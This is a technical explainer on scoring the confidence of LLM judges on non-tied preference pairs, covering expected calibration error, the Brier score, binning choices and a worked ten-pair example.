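# Expected calibration error, AUROC and AUPRC for judge confidence on non-tied preference pairs

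## Pairwise judging and the confidence attached to a verdict

An automatic judge is a model, usually a large language model, that compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many judges also attach a confidence to this verdict, a number that users interpret as the probability that the verdict is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) are three ways to test this interpretation. Researchers usually compute them on pairs for which people chose a winner, excluding ties.

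### The task

The guidelines for human annotators in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) include a simple case. A user asks how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Response A says to add 32 degrees. Response B gives the formula (multiply by 9/5, then add 32) and works through an example. The guidelines rate B as clearly better. A judge makes the same choice when it is given a prompt with the question and both responses, and it outputs the letter A or B. This letter is its verdict, which is correct if it matches the human label for the pair.

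A verdict is therefore "correct" when it agrees with a human preference, but people disagree with each other. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which supplied human preferences for the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, crowdworkers chose between two outputs, and a single crowdworker matched the majority vote of the others only 66% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found more agreement among 58 expert-level labelers, mostly graduate students, who compared answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. When both sides named a winner, two labelers agreed 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a labeler 85% of the time.

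A pair is tied if the human label favors neither response, and non-tied otherwise. Whether a dataset contains tied pairs depends on how the researchers collected the labels. Zheng and colleagues allowed tie votes. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* could not vote for a tie, so a majority label there can be a tie only if the votes split evenly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the TL;DR summarization pairs, labelers rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

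A judge tie, by contrast, comes from the judge's behavior, and the people who labeled the pair may still have had a clear favorite. The judge may declare a tie outright, or it may change its verdict when the two responses swap positions. Zheng and colleagues tested this position bias on deliberately similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave consistent results across the two orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. The researchers' conservative remedy is to run the judge in both orders, count a win only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise record a tie.

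### Why users want to know which verdicts to trust

A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time is wrong on about one pair in seven, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) notes that, among other effects, these errors can swap the ranks of two close models on a leaderboard and produce reward signals that push a model in training toward longer answers instead of better ones.

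The usual response is selective evaluation, in which the user accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and leaves the rest to people or a stronger judge. Coverage is the share of all pairs on which the user accepts the verdict. Raising the threshold usually makes the accepted verdicts more accurate but reduces coverage.

Jung and colleagues built a cascade on this principle. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges each pair first. If its confidence falls below a threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. They set the thresholds using a few hundred human-labeled pairs, starting with a very strict threshold and lowering it as long as a statistical upper bound on the disagreement rate stayed within the user's tolerance. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, the cascade kept agreement with people above 80%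 while covering 79.1% of the pairs. The two cheaper models settled 88.1% of the covered pairs.

The price gap between judges has since widened. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested JEV, a hosted service that returns a probability for each label and no text. It costs $0.044 per thousand judgments, against about $12 for GPT-6. They accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. This was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead describes a judge of factual answers that searches the web when its confidence is low, then flags the case for human review if the search does not settle it.

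All of these schemes depend on the judge's confidence being lower when its verdict is wrong. Whether it is lower depends partly on how the confidence score is obtained.

### How the confidence is computed

**Predictive probability.** Before a language model emits a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Badshah and colleagues strip the prompt of any request for an explanation, so that the letter comes first, and apply the softmax to two logits only, *a* for the token A and *b* for the token B:

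P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b), and P(B) = 1 − P(A).

The verdict is the letter with the higher probability, and that probability is the confidence. Both depend only on the difference between the logits *a* and *b*. If *a* exceeds *b* by 2, the judge returns A with confidence P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88.

Reading confidence from the probability of the verdict letter takes little compute, but it isn't possible with many current judges. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that among the three big commercial families, only GPT models still return token probabilities. Claude models never did, and Google withdrew them from Gemini at version 3.1 Pro. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods relying on a single token's logits also have difficulty with judges that reason before they answer. Such a judge has usually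 written out its conclusion before it gives the letter, so the letter's probability may reflect little more than that text.

**Verbalized confidence** is a number the judge states when the prompt asks for one. Badshah and colleagues add a request to the judging prompt for a score from 0.0 ("total guess") to 1.0 ("absolute certainty"). This works with any model that produces text, but the scores tend to cluster. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that the models they tested on question answering mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. A test set of thousands of pairs can therefore contain only a handful of distinct values, with many pairs sharing the same confidence.

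Researchers have not settled whether stated numbers or token probabilities are the better signal of confidence. Hsiao finds that on recent GPT models, stated confidence holds up better as the task becomes more subjective. This reverses the older advice, but his judges graded single answers, not pairs. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions and shows that the better signal can depend on how researchers measure the comparison, even when the answers are the same.

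A judge's confidence can be estimated by running it several times on the same pair, with enough randomness in its sampling for the verdict to vary, and measuring how often the verdicts agree. Radharapu and colleagues take the most frequent verdict among ten runs and use its share as the confidence, so seven votes for A and three for B give A with confidence 0.7. Xiong and colleagues instead use the share of samples that match an initial answer, which can fall below one half if most samples disagree with that answer. This method doesn't require access to the judge's probabilities, but ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one. The scale is also coarse, since with five votes between two responses the majority's share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0.

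Jung and colleagues designed **Simulated Annotators** to give lower confidence where people would disagree with one another. The judge runs once for each of N human annotators, with K of that annotator's past decisions in the prompt as examples. N and K are both five in their main comparison. Each run gives a probability for each response. The method averages these probabilities over the N runs, picks the response with the larger average, and uses that average as the confidence. For example, if the five runs give P(A) = 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the verdict is A with confidence 0.68.

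Badshah and colleagues instead implemented the method's confidence as a share of votes. Four of the same five runs favor A, so the confidence is 0.8. Results published under the name "Simulated Annotators" can therefore rest on a continuous confidence score or on one that takes only three values.

Badshah and colleagues designed the bidirectional preference entropy signal to counter position bias. The judge compares two responses twice, once in each order, and each run yields a probability that the same response is better. Suppose response A gets 0.90 when it is shown first and 0.40 when it is shown second. The judge then favors whichever response comes first. Running only the order with A first would give a verdict for A with confidence 0.90, while the average over both orders is p = (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65.

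The entropy in the name is a measure of uncertainty computed from this average,

s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which peaks at ln 2, about 0.69, when p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the example it is about 0.65. For metrics that expect a confidence, Badshah and colleagues use c = max(p, 1 − p) instead. Since s falls steadily as c rises, sorting pairs by low entropy and sorting them by high c give the same order.

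Radharapu and colleagues estimate confidence from the judge's internal activations instead of its output. They fit a linear regression, called a probe, on those activations to predict whether the verdict is correct. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of verdicts already marked right or wrong.

These procedures do not share a scale. Take any p between 0 and 1. If p is at least 0.5, then max(p, 1 − p) is p itself; if p is below 0.5, it is 1 − p, which is above 0.5. So c always lies between 0.5 and 1. The floor makes sense for a choice between two responses, because a judge that guesses at random will be right half the time. (If the judge may also answer "tie", there are three labels and the floor drops to one third.)

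A stated number has no such floor. It can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the instruction quoted above assigns 0.0 to a total guess, which actually has a 0.5 chance of being correct. Read as a probability, a stated 0.2 would mean that the other response is better with probability 0.8, so the judge should have picked that one. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by asking generative judges for a probability for every label and requiring the verdict to be the most probable label. With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, the verdict's probability is then at least 0.5.

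| Confidence signal | Judge runs per pair | Needs token probabilities | Possible values with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | 1 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| Verbalized confidence (single score) | 1 or 2 | No | 0 to 1 |
| Majority's share of N votes | N | No | 0.5 to 1, in steps of 1/N |
| Simulated Annotators (averaged) | N, typically 5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bidirectional preference entropy, as c | 2 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |

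### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's confidence can be trustworthy in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of verdicts that are correct at that confidence, so about 80% of the verdicts at 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other, as Radharapu and colleagues warn. Xiong and colleagues, who call discrimination "failure prediction", treat the two as separate tasks.

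Suppose a judge is right on 70% of pairs. If it assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every verdict, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. If it instead assigns 0.99 to every correct verdict and 0.98 to every wrong one, the ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.985 would filter out every error. But the judge is then badly calibrated, because its average confidence is about 0.99 while 30% of its verdicts are wrong.

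Whether a user needs calibrated confidence or only a good ranking depends on how they set the threshold. A good ranking is enough if they have labeled pairs to tune it on. Without labeled pairs, setting the threshold at 0.90 to get 90% agreement relies on the confidence being calibrated. Jung and colleagues tried this approach with GPT-4 as the judge. It met the 90% target on TL;DR in 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and an 85% target on Chatbot Arena in 0.1% of splits.

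### Where the three metrics come from

ECE measures calibration, AUROC measures discrimination, and AUPRC combines discrimination with how often the judge is right. Xiong and colleagues had already used all three to score the confidence of language models in question answering, with one version of AUPRC for correct answers and another for incorrect ones.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., ICLR 2025) applied expected calibration error, AUROC and AUPRC to pairwise judging. It evaluated GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B on the non-tied pairs from AlpacaEval and TL;DR. Where a pair had several human annotations, the majority choice served as the label.

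In *SCOPE*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, Badshah and colleagues adopted the same protocol. They cite Jung and colleagues for the removal of ties, which fits their own two-label formulation. They drew 2,000 non-tied pairs each from MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and later added two more datasets on the same terms. Reporting ECE, AUROC and AUPRC together is a convention that not every paper follows. Li and colleagues report ECE and AUROC but not AUPRC, and Radharapu and colleagues pair ECE with the Kuiper statistic, another calibration measure.

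### Ten pairs as a worked example

The ten invented pairs below are few enough to score by hand under every metric. People chose a winner for each pair, so all are non-tied. The rows are sorted from highest to lowest confidence.

| Pair | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Right |
| 2 | 0.95 | Right |
| 3 | 0.92 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.88 | Right |
| 5 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.78 | Right |
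| 7 | 0.74 | Wrong |
| 8 | 0.66 | Right |
| 9 | 0.62 | Right |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong |

Seven of the ten verdicts are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The mean confidence is 0.793, so the judge is overconfident on average. Every confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, as a predictive probability would, and no two are equal. The least confident verdict is wrong, but so is the third most confident, at 0.92.

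## Expected calibration error: does 80% confidence mean 80% correct?

The judge in the ten-pair example has a mean confidence of 0.793 and is right 70% of the time. Comparing these averages is a weak test of calibration because overconfidence on some pairs can cancel out underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, then averages the gaps.

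### Definition

Most recent work takes its definition from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Applied to a judge, confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(verdict is correct | confidence = p) = p.

Calibration is a property of groups of verdicts. A single verdict is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that a confidence of 0.8 was incorrect.

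Meteorologists checked their forecasts this way long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten probability ranges and counts how often it rained in each. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

Anyone choosing a judge will probably have to run this check themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

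The ideal form of ECE is the average distance between a confidence value c and the accuracy at that value:

ECE = E[ |P(verdict is correct | confidence = c) − c| ].

We can't compute this directly from a finite test set if confidence is continuous. In the ten-pair example, no two verdicts share a confidence, so the "accuracy at 0.88" is computed from one verdict and can only be 0 or 1. The usual solution is to bin verdicts with similar confidences and treat each bin as one confidence level.

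### Computing ECE on the ten pairs

Suppose there are n verdicts and M bins. Bin m holds n_m verdicts, with mean confidence conf_m and a share acc_m of correct verdicts. Then

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where the sum runs over all M bins. Badshah and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. The same bins applied to the ten pairs leave everything below 0.5 empty and give the following.

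| Confidence range | Pairs | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.283 | 0.085 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4, 5 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 6, 7 | 0.760 | 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.052 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 8, 9 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.550 | 0.055 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.291** |

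The top bin, for example, holds three of the ten verdicts. Two of the three are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.950 − 0.667 = 0.283, and the bin adds 0.3 × 0.283 = 0.085 to the expected calibration error.

An ECE of 0.291 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 29 percentage points on average across bins, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. With so few pairs, much of this gap could be due to chance. Pair 10 is alone in its bin, so it would have contributed at least 0.045 even if its verdict had been right. The ECE also depends on the number and type of bins.

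Guo and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.55, from a bin that contains only pair 10.

### The reliability diagram and the direction of error

A reliability diagram plots the same bins as points, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct verdicts on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated judge has all its points on the diagonal. If the judge is overconfident in a bin, that bin's point falls below the line, and if it is underconfident, the point falls above. The ten pairs give three points below the diagonal (at confidences 0.95, 0.76 and 0.55) and two above it (at 0.865 and 0.64).

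These diagrams don't show how many verdicts each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a point based on one pair looks as reliable as one based on a thousand. Some authors also plot each point at the center of its bin instead of at the bin's mean confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can move a perfectly calibrated model's points off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width.

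ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, which discards the direction shown in the diagram. A judge that always reports 0.9 and one that always reports 0.7 both have an ECE of 0.1 if each is right 80% of the time. A user who wants 85% agreement and trusts the reported confidence would accept every verdict from the overconfident judge and miss the target, but would send every verdict from the underconfident judge to human reviewers.

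The difference between mean confidence and accuracy does have a sign, and ECE can never be smaller than its absolute value. The proof takes two steps. Weighting each bin's mean confidence by its share of the verdicts gives the overall mean confidence, and weighting each bin's accuracy in the same way gives the overall accuracy. So

mean confidence − accuracy = Σ (n_m / n) · (conf_m − acc_m).

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and therefore

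|mean confidence − accuracy| ≤ Σ (n_m / n) · |conf_m − acc_m| = ECE.

In the ten-pair example, the overconfident bins contribute 0.085 + 0.052 + 0.055 = 0.192 and the underconfident bins contribute 0.027 + 0.072 = 0.099. Their sum is the ECE, 0.291, and their difference is the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy, 0.793 − 0.70 = 0.093. The ECE equals the overall gap unless some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, so an ECE well above the gap shows that the judge makes both kinds of error, at least on the test set.

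### A perfect score from a constant confidence

The judge described earlier, which reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every pair, has an ECE of zero. If the ten verdicts stay the same but each has a confidence of 0.70, all ten fall into one bin and the ECE drops from 0.291 to zero. A threshold at or below 0.70 then accepts all ten, including the three errors, and any higher threshold accepts none.

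Anyone with a labeled sample can get a low ECE by measuring the judge's accuracy on the sample and using that number as the confidence for every future verdict. If accuracy is 0.70 on the sample and 0.72 on new pairs, the ECE is 0.02, which would look excellent in a results table. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this among the weaknesses of ECE. It matters particularly for verbalized confidence, because a judge that states nearly the same number on every pair can get a low ECE if that number happens to be close to its accuracy.

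### Errors that cancel between A and B

Expected calibration error can also be zero for a miscalibrated judge because errors for the two positions can cancel. Suppose 200 pairs are split into two equal groups. In one group the judge gives P(A) = 0.8, and people prefer A in 70% of the pairs. In the other it gives P(A) = 0.2, and people prefer A in 10%. The judge has 80% confidence in its choice in both groups and is right in 80% of all pairs, so the calibration error computed from that confidence is zero, even though P(A) is 0.1 too high in each group.

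| Pairs | P(A) | People prefer A | Verdict | Confidence | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 70% | A | 0.8 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 10% | B | 0.8 | 90% |

All 200 verdicts have confidence 0.8 and 160 of them are correct, so ECE computed on verdict confidence is zero. But P(A) is too high by 0.1 for both A verdicts and B verdicts, so ECE computed on P(A) is 0.1. The judge is biased toward A, which makes it overconfident when it picks A and underconfident when it picks B, and these errors cancel when the verdicts are pooled. If a user accepts verdicts at 0.8 confidence, the A verdicts will be wrong three times as often as the B verdicts.

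Gupta and Ramdas (2021) described this problem for classifiers with three or more labels in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. In their main example, a model diagnoses one of two diseases, each with confidence 0.6. It is right 20% of the time about one disease and every time about the other, so the pooled accuracy is 60%. They propose grouping predictions by label as well as by confidence, which here raises the ECE from 0 to 0.4. Splitting the groups this way never lowers the ideal ECE, for the same reason that ECE is never below the overall gap.

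They also found the problem in a real image classifier, ResNet-50. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy nearly matched the mean confidence of 0.545. But within this group, the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, ECE grouped by label was often two to three times the pooled ECE.

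If P(A) is calibrated at every value, then the confidence of the verdict is calibrated too, but the reverse can fail, as it does for the 200 pairs. They are a counterexample to the statement by Silva Filho and colleagues that the usual definitions of calibration, including calibration of the top prediction and of each class, are equivalent when there are only two labels. A researcher can check either letter, because a two-class model calibrated for one class is also calibrated for the other. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) includes a short proof of this. When P(B) is q, P(A) is 1 − q, and if people then prefer A with probability 1 − q, they prefer B with probability q.

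Badshah and colleagues compute ECE on max(p, 1 − p), the confidence of the verdict, so this kind of cancellation can occur in their scores for judges that see only one order. They randomize which response comes first, which balances the positions across the dataset but doesn't remove the judge's position bias on any single pair. Bidirectional preference entropy handles this better because it averages over both orders, which gives the same result whichever response comes first. For other signals, a researcher can calculate ECE separately for A verdicts and B verdicts. The results for one judge are little guide to another's, because order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, according to the research that *DIAL* (2026) reviews.

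A judge's errors can also cancel across groups defined by something other than position. It might be overconfident when it prefers the longer response and underconfident when it prefers the shorter one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats judge biases as miscalibration on particular groups of pairs. For instance, a judge that favors answers from its own model family is overconfident on those answers. The paper's correction adjusts an existing judge's probabilities to reduce miscalibration on many groups at once, including some that nobody specified in advance.

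### Comparing judges of different accuracy

Researchers often use ECE to decide which of two models is better calibrated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that such comparisons mix up confidence with accuracy.

A more accurate judge can have a lower ECE even if its confidence separates right from wrong verdicts no better. Suppose two judges are overconfident in every bin, so that ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Both have a mean confidence of 0.9 on their correct verdicts and 0.8 on their wrong ones, but one is right on 70% of pairs and the other on 80%. The less accurate judge has a mean confidence of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87 and an ECE of 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17. The more accurate one has a mean confidence of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.08.

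Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open-weight models on each of five question-answering datasets, for 40 comparisons in total. A pair might be a large and a small model from the same family, or one model with and without extended reasoning. Across the comparisons, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.670 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's accuracy advantage over the other in its pair, the larger its calibration advantage tended to be.

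They propose three corrections:

- **Instance-aligned** comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The median comparison retained 78% of the questions.
- **Distribution-aligned** comparison keeps every question but reweights one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from 80% down to 70%, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.
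- **Candidate-aligned** comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains one answer from each.

The corrections can change which model has the lower ECE. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B was right 71.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41.4%. With verbalized confidence, the larger model had the lower raw ECE, 0.206 against 0.328. Reweighting the larger model's results to match the smaller model's accuracy raised its ECE to 0.400, above the smaller model's. When both models rated the same pool of answers, the larger model again had the lower ECE, 0.186 against 0.284.

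There were 120 comparisons of ECE across three ways of obtaining confidence. At least one correction reversed the ranking in 86 of them. Only 31 met the stricter requirement that the 95% intervals for the raw and corrected differences lie on opposite sides of zero. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Reweighting can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. A judge that reports 0.8 on every pair and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero. Reweighting the pairs to bring its accuracy down to 70% leaves its confidence at 0.8 and raises its ECE to 0.1. A user who plans to run this judge on pairs like the original ones should use the original ECE, because the judge will be right 80% of the time. The reweighted figures are more useful to a researcher comparing how well each model's confidence responds to its own errors.

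The experiments also included no pairwise judges or proprietary models, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether their corrected rankings predict which model works better in selective prediction. The arithmetic still applies to judges. The four judges that Badshah and colleagues tested differed in accuracy by about 5 points on MT-Bench and 12 points on RewardBench when each used a single order, so ECE comparisons between judges are riskier on RewardBench. Comparing two confidence signals on the same verdicts avoids this problem. Predictive probability and verbalized confidence can be compared this way because both scored the same A or B answer in that study. Bidirectional preference entropy averages over both orders, which changes some verdicts, so comparing it with either of those signals does not avoid the problem.

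### The Brier score

Researchers who object to ECE often recommend the Brier score (Brier, 1950), which needs no bins. It is the average of (c − z)² over all verdicts, where c is the confidence of a verdict and z is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

On the ten pairs, the squared errors add up to 2.0447, giving a Brier score of 0.2045. Pair 3, the wrong verdict with confidence 0.92, contributes 0.8464, more than the seven correct verdicts combined. A constant confidence of 0.70 scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The original confidences are therefore slightly better on Brier score, while the constant is better on ECE, with zero against 0.291.

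The reason is that the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability. If a verdict has probability p of being correct and the judge reports c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the reported confidence, so the minimum is at c = p. If a judge can distinguish verdicts that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely, its expected score is therefore worse when it reports their average probability of being correct for all of them.

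Grouping the verdicts by confidence splits the score into three parts. With a for overall accuracy,

Brier score = Σ (n_m / n)(conf_m − acc_m)² − Σ (n_m / n)(acc_m − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum is the calibration term, which resembles ECE with squared gaps. The second is resolution, which measures how much each group's accuracy differs from overall accuracy. It lowers the score, so more resolution is better. The last term depends only on overall accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues combine the last two terms into a "refinement loss", a(1 − a) minus resolution.

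For the constant judge, calibration and resolution are both zero, so the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the original confidences, the five bins give a calibration term of 0.0974 and a resolution of 0.0933, so the three parts combine to give 0.2141. The actual score is 0.0096 lower because the split is exact only when all verdicts in a group have the same confidence, and binning discards differences within a bin, such as pair 3 having the lowest confidence in its bin. Without that 0.0096 difference, the original confidences would score worse than the constant judge on these ten pairs.

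The 200 A/B pairs have a Brier score of 0.16, whether computed from P(A) or from the confidence of the verdict, because swapping A for B leaves each squared error unchanged. Grouping the pairs by P(A) gives a calibration term of 0.01, a resolution term of 0.09 and an uncertainty term of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because people prefer A on 40% of pairs. The terms add up exactly to the Brier score, as 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16. Correcting the judge's lean toward A by changing P(A) from 0.8 to 0.7 and from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the Brier score to 0.15. ECE on the confidence of the verdict is zero both before and after the correction.

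The Brier score varies with accuracy, so it does not solve the problem of comparing judges with different accuracies. Yang and colleagues show that if two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers and the same distribution on wrong ones, the score is a linear function of accuracy. A perfectly calibrated judge with constant confidence scores 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.16 at 80%.

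The Brier score is also harder to interpret than ECE. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence is off by ten percentage points on average, when measured bin by bin. A Brier score of 0.2045 can't be read this way because it mixes calibration, resolution and accuracy in squared units. A reader needs at least the judge's accuracy, to work out what a constant confidence would have scored, and the score's separate terms. Those terms show whether a poor score comes from miscalibrated confidence or from confidence that doesn't distinguish correct judgments from wrong ones. The scale can also vary between papers. Brier's original definition adds up the squared errors for all labels, which doubles the result when there are two labels, so the ten pairs would score 0.409.

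## How the choice of bins changes expected calibration error

With bins of width 0.1, the ten pairs have an ECE of 0.291. Other choices of bins give values from 0.093 to 0.349 for the same verdicts and confidences.

| Bins | Bins in use | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One bin | 1 | 0.093 |
| Five of equal width | 3 | 0.133 |
| Five of equal mass | 5 | 0.181 |
| Fifteen of equal width | 6 | 0.281 |
| Ten of equal width | 5 | 0.291 |
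| Twenty of equal width | 8 | 0.349 |
| One pair per bin | 10 | 0.349 |

Equal-width bins cut the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of verdicts, so they are narrow where many verdicts have similar confidences and wide where few do. With five equal-mass bins, pairs 1 and 2 share a bin. Their mean confidence is 0.965 and both verdicts are right, so the gap is 0.035. The gaps in the other four bins are 0.400, 0.185, 0.200 and 0.085, and the average of all five is 0.181.

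Splitting a bin, like grouping verdicts by label, can raise ECE but never lower it. In one bin, pairs 6 and 7 add 0.052 to the ECE. In separate bins, pair 6 is underconfident by 0.22 and pair 7 is overconfident by 0.74, and together they add 0.096. Going from five to ten to twenty equal-width bins splits existing bins each time, so ECE can't fall. Fifteen bins can give a slightly lower ECE than ten because they don't keep all the edges of the ten.

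### Wide bins and thin bins go wrong in opposite directions

With a single bin, ECE is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence in some verdicts cancels underconfidence in others. Narrower bins allow less of this cancellation, but each one holds fewer verdicts, so its share of correct verdicts is a noisier estimate of the judge's true accuracy at that confidence.

One pair per bin is the extreme case. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives a verdict confidence c. The verdict is right with probability c, which leaves a gap of 1 − c, and wrong with probability 1 − c, which leaves a gap of c. The expected gap is

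c(1 − c) + (1 − c)c = 2c(1 − c),

or 0.32 at c = 0.8. The average of this quantity over the ten confidences in the example is 0.289. A perfectly calibrated judge with these confidences would therefore have an average ECE of 0.289, not far below the 0.349 in the table.

The same reasoning works for bins of width 0.1, but we have to add up all the ways the verdicts in each bin could turn out. With those bins, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an average ECE of 0.230. This judge's ECE was 0.291, so the ten pairs give very little evidence that it is miscalibrated.

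### How much ECE comes from chance

For larger test sets there is a simple approximation. Take a bin with n verdicts from a perfectly calibrated judge whose accuracy in that bin is a. The share of correct verdicts varies from one test set to another, with standard deviation

σ = √(a(1 − a)/n).

If n isn't too small, the difference between this share and the confidence is roughly normal with mean zero. ECE uses the absolute value of the difference, and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, about 0.80σ. The expected gap in the bin is therefore about

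√(2/π) · √(a(1 − a)/n).

If N verdicts fill M bins evenly, the expected ECE is about 0.80 · √(a(1 − a)M/N), so it doubles with four times as many bins and halves with four times as many verdicts.

Each of Badshah and colleagues' main datasets has 2,000 pairs, so five equally filled bins would hold 400 verdicts each. If accuracy is 0.8 in every bin, σ is 0.02 and a perfectly calibrated judge has an expected ECE of about 0.016. With 350 pairs, each bin has 70 verdicts and the expected ECE is about 0.038. Using twenty bins would double these ECE values to 0.032 and 0.076. A real judge's accuracy varies from bin to bin, but the results are almost the same if the five bins have accuracies of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

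Subtracting these figures from a published ECE would be a mistake, because chance inflates ECE a lot when the judge is nearly calibrated but very little when the true gaps are large compared with σ. If the judge is overconfident by 0.05 in every bin, the average ECE with 350 pairs is about 0.057, and subtracting 0.038 would leave only 0.019. With 2,000 pairs, the average ECE is almost exactly 0.050.

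The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so 2,000 pairs from it include an average of 25 per question. If a judge that misreads a question tends to get several of that question's pairs wrong, the sample contains less information than 2,000 pairs from separate questions would, and chance adds more to the ECE than the formula predicts.

### Half the bins are empty when confidence starts at 0.5

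Ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1 are a common default, but when confidence can't fall below 0.5, at most five of them can contain verdicts. With fifteen bins, at most eight can, and the lowest of these is centered on 0.5, so only its upper half can contain verdicts.

The floor on predictive probability complicates comparisons with a single verbalized score, which can fill all ten bins. The number of bins in use affects both how much overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin and how much sampling noise adds to ECE. At an accuracy of 0.8, for example, 2,000 perfectly calibrated verdicts have an expected ECE of 0.023 when spread evenly over ten bins and 0.016 when spread evenly over five. In practice, verbalized scores tend to crowd near the top and may occupy fewer bins than token probabilities do, so the distortion can favor either measure.

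Placing all ten bins between 0.5 and 1 instead gives an expected calibration error of 0.349 on the ten pairs, the same as twenty bins over the full range. Ten pairs are far too few for bins this narrow, so the estimate isn't more accurate. The extra resolution is more useful with thousands of pairs. To compare signals with different ranges, it is usually better to use the same number of equal-mass bins for each, as long as the signals take many different values.

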